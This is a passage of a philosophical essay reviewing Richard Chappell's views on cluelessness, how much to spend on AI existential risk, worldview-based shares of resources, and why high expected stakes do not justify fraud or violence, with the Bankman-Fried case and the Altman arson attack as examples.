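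Chappell doesn't think any neutral procedure could settle such disputes, and he defended a similar position about ethics long before these posts. In *Knowing What Matters* (2012), a chapter for a collection on the philosopher Derek Parfit, Chappell considers people who sincerely believe that pain is good. Nobody can refute them without assuming something they deny. Chappell concludes that this is no reason to stop believing that pain is bad, because people can reason only from what seems true to them, and they don't have to treat every consistent moral view as equally likely.

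The chapter also distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Disagreement with a reliable person who reasons in much the same way is evidence that somebody has made a mistake. Similarly, if two thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, and each owner has some reason to doubt their own. But if two people have made no mistakes and differ only in their starting assumptions, Chappell thinks it makes no difference to either of them whether the other is real or imaginary, because the other person only draws attention to a consistent view that one already had reason to reject.

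Chappell's dispute with Thorstad looks more like the thermometer case. Both are trained philosophers who disagree about a factual question and accept broadly the same standards of evidence, so by the chapter's test each should treat the other's view as some evidence that his own is mistaken. The result depends on how they combine their estimates. If one says 1% and the other says 10⁻¹⁵, the ordinary average is 0.5%, and Chappell's argument is almost unaffected. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about one in 300 million.

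### Cluelessness

A more radical objection is that nobody can tell whether an act's long-run effects will be good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) gives the example of a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-a-Wish. The malaria charity does more good in the short run, but the unknown later effects are probably much larger, and there's little reason to think they cancel out.

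Chappell first answered that the possibility of cluelessness makes no difference to what people should do. Suppose someone gives some credence to being clueless and some to the view that education, good government and economic growth tend to be good for the far future. Being clueless would give them no reason to prefer any option, so they should act on the second view.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written a series of posts on cluelessness, replied that this fails if credences are imprecise. On this view, a person with very poor evidence should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Each option then has a range of expected values, and one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the range.

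Suppose the unknown effects of saving a child could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 in expectation. Adding 1 for the child's life gives a range of −999 to +1,001, which still doesn't show that saving the child is better than doing nothing. Giving some credence to a more confident view doesn't help much. If someone splits their credence equally between this clueless view and one on which saving the child is worth +10, the combined range is about −495 to +505. The whole range is positive only if they give the clueless view less than about 1% credence.

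Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, introduced an Effective Altruism Forum competition for responses to DiGiovanni's series. The Forum followed it with a themed week in August 2026. Chappell missed the competition deadline but posted a fuller reply that week, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. He says it is often very hard to tell what would be best, and that he often can't. He distinguishes this difficulty from cluelessness, the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated. Chappell is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad in expectation than he is in the combined premises of DiGiovanni's argument.

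One of those premises is that any precise probability would be arbitrary. Chappell responds that there may be a precise credence that the evidence best supports, even if nobody has a method for finding it. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who thinks that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that people have to compare the two positions and decide which is more credible. Someone could ask the same question about expecting the future to resemble the past, and he thinks that refusing to rely on contestable judgments leads to radical scepticism.

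He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare that is meant to hold even if the long-run outcomes are incomparable. Suppose someone can't rank an Alpine holiday against a beach holiday, even with $20 added to either one. One closed bag holds a ticket for the Alpine holiday and another holds a ticket for the beach holiday, but the person doesn't know which is which. The bag on the right also contains $20. Hare argues that they should clearly take the right-hand bag, even though they know they couldn't rank the two options once they saw the tickets. The $20 is a reason to choose that bag, and their ignorance about the tickets isn't a reason to choose the other. In the same way, Chappell says, saving a child's life is a reason to act, and ignorance about the far future isn't a reason to refrain.

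The example works because the person's ignorance is the same for both bags. DiGiovanni's objection applies when people have reasons on both sides that don't seem to balance exactly, so treating them as balanced would be more precise than the evidence supports. Chappell partly accepts this. He mentions the suggestion that clearing forests for factory farms might reduce overall suffering by reducing the number of insects, and says the expected value in such a case is a judgment call. Hare's argument therefore helps most when people know nothing about the long-run effects. This is rarely true of efforts to shape the far future, because people usually have several conflicting clues.

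Chappell's remaining defence is value correlation, his term for the principle that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run. He regards this as common sense and allows many exceptions. If true, it supports saving lives and preventing wars, but it is less useful for choosing between speculative projects with few visible effects.

### AI risk

In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell leans towards a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from all causes this century and considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable. He admits these are "basically made-up numbers", which he gets by spreading his credence over several ways of estimating the risk. Humanity's survival so far suggests the risk is low, but many AI experts are very worried, and earlier hominids did badly when more intelligent competitors appeared. He compares the situation to living near a nuclear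 power plant, where a resident can think a serious accident very unlikely and still want the plant to employ safety engineers.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, makes a shorter case that doesn't depend on longtermism. He claims that humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, and even slower progress could gradually take control away from people. Credible near-term risks of this size call for urgent research and precautions, so AI risk does too. The 1% is the chance of building superintelligence, not of extinction. If it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction within five years would be 0.1%, or about eight million expected deaths.

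A commenter called fergusq argued that even 1% was too high, because any given decade is very unlikely to produce superintelligence and existing language models were not a step towards it. People were excited about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose digital computer didn't arrive for another century. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress and in which many experts take the possibility seriously. He thought people in the 1840s should also have regarded rapid progress as unusually likely, even if they were 99% sure they would soon hit an obstacle.

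The commenter also argued that AI safety was no longer neglected, and that nobody could usefully study the safety of a technology that didn't exist yet. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to judge. That leaves a large gap in the case for funding it, because a high risk makes a project valuable only if the project reduces that risk.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, before counting any future generations. Others would put the benefit far lower. Vasco Grilo, for example, guessed in reply to Chappell that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is only about one in 10 million.

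### From high stakes to a share of the money

None of this determines how much money AI risk should get. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on existential risk, but he says 0.001% would be imprudently low. Annual world output is about $118 trillion, so 0.001% is roughly $1.2 billion a year, and his limits allow almost any budget a government or donor would consider.

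Chappell's proposal to divide resources among worldviews is meant to fill this gap, but it sets each worldview's share by credence alone. If a donor's credence in the high-stakes model set the share in the same way, an argument that a 1% chance is enough to make the stakes enormous would justify giving only 1% of the money to the work that model supports.

Chappell can avoid this by distinguishing confidence in a model from confidence in a worldview. His long-shots worldview appeals to people who trust explicit estimates of expected value. Someone could give the time of perils a probability of only 1% but be 10% confident that such estimates should guide spending, and so give long-shots $10. The delegate for that worldview could then take stakes fully into account and might spend all $10 on AI risk. Stakes would affect how a worldview's money is spent without changing how much it gets.

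Fixed shares make the mugger and the time of carols less threatening. A worldview with a credibility of one in a million gets a hundredth of a cent out of $100, however high the stakes would be if it were true. Chappell made a similar point in June 2026, when he wrote that a worldview included by mistake would get only its small share.

But the same limit applies when the high-stakes worldview is right. If AI threatens everyone alive, a donor who is 10% confident in long-shots still gives them only $10. Because Chappell is concerned with society's overall spending, a donor can give everything to AI risk while the world spends too little on it. Whether the world spends too little depends on how much others already spend and what share the long-shots worldview deserves, and high expected stakes don't determine either.

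## Why high stakes do not license breaking moral rules

Capped shares limit how much money goes to a mistaken worldview, but fraud and violence can do enormous damage on a small budget. Chappell therefore adds a second safeguard, against extremism, in *The train to crazy town* (2026), the post that proposes the shares. He begins by advising people to form beliefs freely without feeling bound to act on them.

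### Believing something without acting on it

Chappell finds when teaching applied ethics that undergraduates' reasoning is most obviously self-serving on topics such as charity and eating meat, where they feel they have to defend what they already do. A student who thinks every moral belief demands immediate action can keep eating meat only by concluding that animals hardly matter. If the student could say instead, "I don't do as much as I should, and it's on my to-do list", the question of how much animals matter would stay open. Chappell bets that society would make more moral progress this way, if people ordered their lists sensibly.

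One commenter cited as precedents Descartes, who kept his ethical views and habits fixed while he investigated what he could know for certain, and Kant, who thought people should be free to say what they liked as long as they obeyed the king. But the commenter added that people must eventually resolve the tension between what they know and how they act.

That seems right, since a to-do list that nobody works through is only an excuse. Chappell also needs an answer for people who are too willing to act. Someone who believes they ought to kill for a cause needs a reason to hold back, and being told that they don't have to kill doesn't give them one.

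### Widening and narrowing options

Chappell wants speculative reasoning to guide practice when it expands people's options and protects them against more kinds of moral disaster, as arguments for caring about shrimp or the far future do. When it tends to narrow people's options or expose them to new disasters, he would keep it in the philosophy seminar. His examples of this second kind are arguments for gambling with the world's existence, putting people into experience machines (devices that would give them pleasant simulated lives), stealing to give to charity, and assassination.

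An assassin could dispute this classification by arguing that an AI company is about to cause human extinction and that killing its chief executive would keep humanity's options open. Peaceful proposals can also be hard to classify. A ban on training larger AI models would take options away from companies and their customers, but it might also prevent a disaster. To decide which effect matters more, people have to estimate how likely the disaster is, and they usually disagree about that, so Chappell's distinction begs the question as a principle.

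It works better as a rule of thumb if people apply it by checking features they can agree on. One is whether they could reverse a mistake. A donor who stops believing that shrimp feel pain can give elsewhere next year, and a government can lift a ban, but nobody can undo a murder or restore a destroyed world. Another is whether the harm is certain while the benefit is a guess. These checks count against most of the acts on Chappell's list, and people can use them without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Theft is less clear, because a thief can sometimes repay the money. Inaction can also have irreversible effects, so the checks don't settle how much a government should do about a possible catastrophe.

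### Double or nothing

Chappell uses Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of where abstract reasoning can lead. Bankman-Fried, a prominent longtermist, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for gambling with customers' deposits. Tyler Cowen once asked him whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of everything disappearing (Cowen, 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). According to Tsipursky (2022), he would, for the chance of reaching "an enormously valuable existence". At his sentencing, the judge described him as a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on earth.

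Let the world's present value be 1, and suppose that winning doubles it. The expected value after one round is:

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so someone who maximizes expected value never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 times its starting value, but the chance that the world still exists is only 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. If it does still exist, it is 1,024 times as valuable as before.

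Chappell wrote a post on these gambles in 2022. In *2022 in review*, he says in summary that the gambles seem like a bad deal and asks what the best theoretical explanation is.

One possible explanation is that a second Earth would add less value than the first. At odds of 51%, a single round is worth playing only if the second Earth adds at least 96% as much value as the first. It could easily add less than that on a variable value view, which makes the value of extra lives depend on how many there already are. Chappell mentions such views in *Puzzles for Everyone* (2022) as a possible solution to some problems about the value of future populations. But this explanation doesn't help if the prize is defined as twice the value, as it is in Chappell's 2026 description of the gamble. *Flipping Out*, a forum post defending Bankman-Fried's answer, makes the prize "slightly more than double everything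 I value" and argues that a utilitarian should accept.

People can refuse such gambles without settling the theory. The game breaks even at 50%, so a player who thinks the chance of winning is 51% will lose on average if that estimate is more than one percentage point too high. Nobody could estimate the odds of destroying the world that precisely, and nobody would survive a loss to learn from it.

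### Why calculations in favour of rule-breaking are usually wrong

Chappell also argues against theft and violence on the grounds that people make mistakes. He rejects naive instrumentalism, which means breaking ordinary moral rules whenever one calculates that the result will be better. In *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022), he compares a naive utilitarian to an archer who ignores the wind, aims straight at the target and misses. A better archer allows for the wind, so she seems to aim off-target but is more likely to hit it. Similarly, a prudent utilitarian still tries to do the most good, but follows reliable rules because rough calculations tend to go wrong.

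Suppose that breaking a rule gains 100 when the calculation behind it is right and loses 1,000 when it is wrong. If p is the chance that the calculation is right, breaking the rule pays only when:

100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.91

People who feel 95% sure would expect to gain 45 on average. But if people who feel that sure are right only 80% of the time, they lose 120 on average. They can't discover this by checking how sure they feel, because their confidence is itself too high.

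Chappell expects such mistakes for several reasons, some of them listed by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. People often lack the time or information to calculate well, and their own interests distort their judgment. Even a justified violation can become a precedent for unjustified ones. Chappell adds that misconduct by utilitarians discourages others from adopting an ethic that could save many lives. He concludes that violating people's rights is "practically guaranteed to have negative expected value", and that the idea normally shouldn't even occur to a prudent utilitarian, just as swerving into oncoming traffic doesn't occur to a prudent driver.

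But the stakes might be high enough to change the result. A commenter called freedomandutility thought many prudent utilitarians would still steal money for AI safety research, especially as advanced AI came closer, given the infinite expected value of preventing extinction. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called it "intellectually inconsistent" to believe the future has astronomical stakes while insisting on acting with integrity.

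Chappell replies that higher stakes make it more important to choose the better option, but don't make cheating any more likely to be the better option. In the example, if the gain and the loss both become a thousand times larger, the calculation still has to be right 91% of the time. If only the gain grows, to 100,000, the calculation has to be right only about 1% of the time. His reply therefore works only if the possible loss grows along with the possible gain.

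Chappell thinks it does, because dishonesty damages the cause it is supposed to help. He argues that Bankman-Fried's fraud was clearly bad in expectation for longtermism, even ignoring the customers, because it drove away funders and researchers. Longtermist causes would have been fine, he says, if Bankman-Fried's trading firm had simply gone bankrupt. (He takes no position on whether Bankman-Fried meant the fraud as a way to help those causes.)

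This argument is convincing for a movement that expects to need public trust for decades, but less so close to a deadline. If a catastrophe were a year away, a thief might expect the money to help immediately and most of the damage to trust to come too late to matter. Chappell allows that there may be exceptions but doesn't think people can reliably identify them in advance. Someone convinced that time has run out is probably in an especially bad position to judge.

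### Common sense as a test

Chappell suggests asking whether common sense would accept the situation as a legitimate exception to the usual rule. It would accept lying to a murderer at the door who is looking for a victim, but not defrauding customers to fund a charity. He recommends this test because common sense may contain useful information that a calculation leaves out, and because it affects how other people will react to an act and so how much the act will damage one's reputation.

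Ben Millwood objected earlier that common sense about charity has had little feedback to keep it accurate. That objection is weaker for moral rules, because people have long experience of what happens when others lie, steal and kill.

The test can still repeat a society's moral mistakes. In a slaveholding town, many people would not have accepted hiding an escaped slave as an exception to the law. Chappell trusts common sense more when an act seems atrocious than when choosing which causes to support, so the test is better suited to ruling out murder than to ruling out every kind of lawbreaking.

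### AI risk and violence

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. According to Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the 20-year-old accused of the attack had written about AI's risk to humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a White House figure who told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite". The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* also blamed the movement and, in The AI Daily Brief's summary, asked what moral framework would let people who believe the threat is existential do no more than write op-eds.

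Chappell denies that calling AI an existential risk incites violence against the people who run AI companies. Politics also has high stakes, and people must be able to recognize this without supporting political assassination. Anyone who thinks high stakes automatically justify violence, he argues, has already accepted naive instrumentalism. He would reply that using bad means is counterproductive. He calls this an empirical belief, but one that people should hold as firmly as the belief that liberal democracy is better than dictatorship.

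This shows that people who warn about AI aren't committed to endorsing violence. Their warnings could still make violence more likely, because some listeners will draw conclusions that don't follow. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that toning down the language would help. AI's promoters may also contribute. Experts interviewed by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, thought presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive could make people desperate.

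A consequentialist has to consider both these effects and the harm of keeping quiet about a real danger. There is little evidence about how large these effects are. Shortly after the attack, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence. A reasonable policy would be to describe the risk accurately while arguing against violence.

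### Whether deontology would do better

Chappell disagrees with philosophers who think the way to prevent extremism is to reject consequentialism in favour of deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. He says that almost all deontologists today are moderates, who think moral constraints give way when enough is at stake. They hold that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but right to kill one if that is the only way to save the world. Someone who believes that an assassination would prevent human extinction is in the second situation, so moderate deontology gives them no reason to stop.

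A deontologist could answer that a higher threshold still matters. Suppose killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 lives in expectation. Someone who follows this rule would not kill after wrongly calculating that it would save five people, but a naive utilitarian would. Chappell's claim that deontology is "no help" is therefore too strong for ordinary causes.

The threshold constrains people much less when they are worried about extinction. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is well over the threshold. Even if the threshold were a million lives, a one-in-8,000 chance would be enough to reach it. Including future generations would make either threshold far easier to pass.

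Deontologists would do better to allow breaking a constraint only when a person knows, or almost knows, that doing so is necessary and will work. In thought experiments, such knowledge can be stipulated, but real assassins don't have it. The requirement would rule out killing for a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, whatever the stakes, and its defenders wouldn't have to show that violence usually backfires. In this respect it is more secure than Chappell's position, but it still wouldn't stop a fanatic who is wrongly certain. That person needs a reason to distrust their own certainty, which supports Chappell's view that the solution is "more epistemic than moral".

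Another commenter suggested that many people remain dissatisfied with this because they value integrity for its own sake. They find it a suspicious coincidence that a theory giving integrity no intrinsic value should agree with them in every realistic case. Chappell answered that unless they are absolutists, they too think integrity must give way when the future of humanity depends on it, so it is hard to see how its intrinsic value could change what a longtermist should do. It could do so through the near-certainty requirement, which would lead people who value integrity to refuse gambles that a utilitarian might take.

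Chappell also raises an objection he calls the "curse of deontology". Many deontologists think each person has a special reason to avoid doing wrong themselves. In an interview with Tina Lee Forsee, *Discussing ethical altruism and consequentialism vs. deontology*, he argues that this view implies bystanders should want other people to act wrongly whenever that would serve the common good. A deontologist who thought an assassination would save the world might refuse to commit it but still hope that somebody else would. People who expect violence to make things worse have no reason to hope that anyone commits it.
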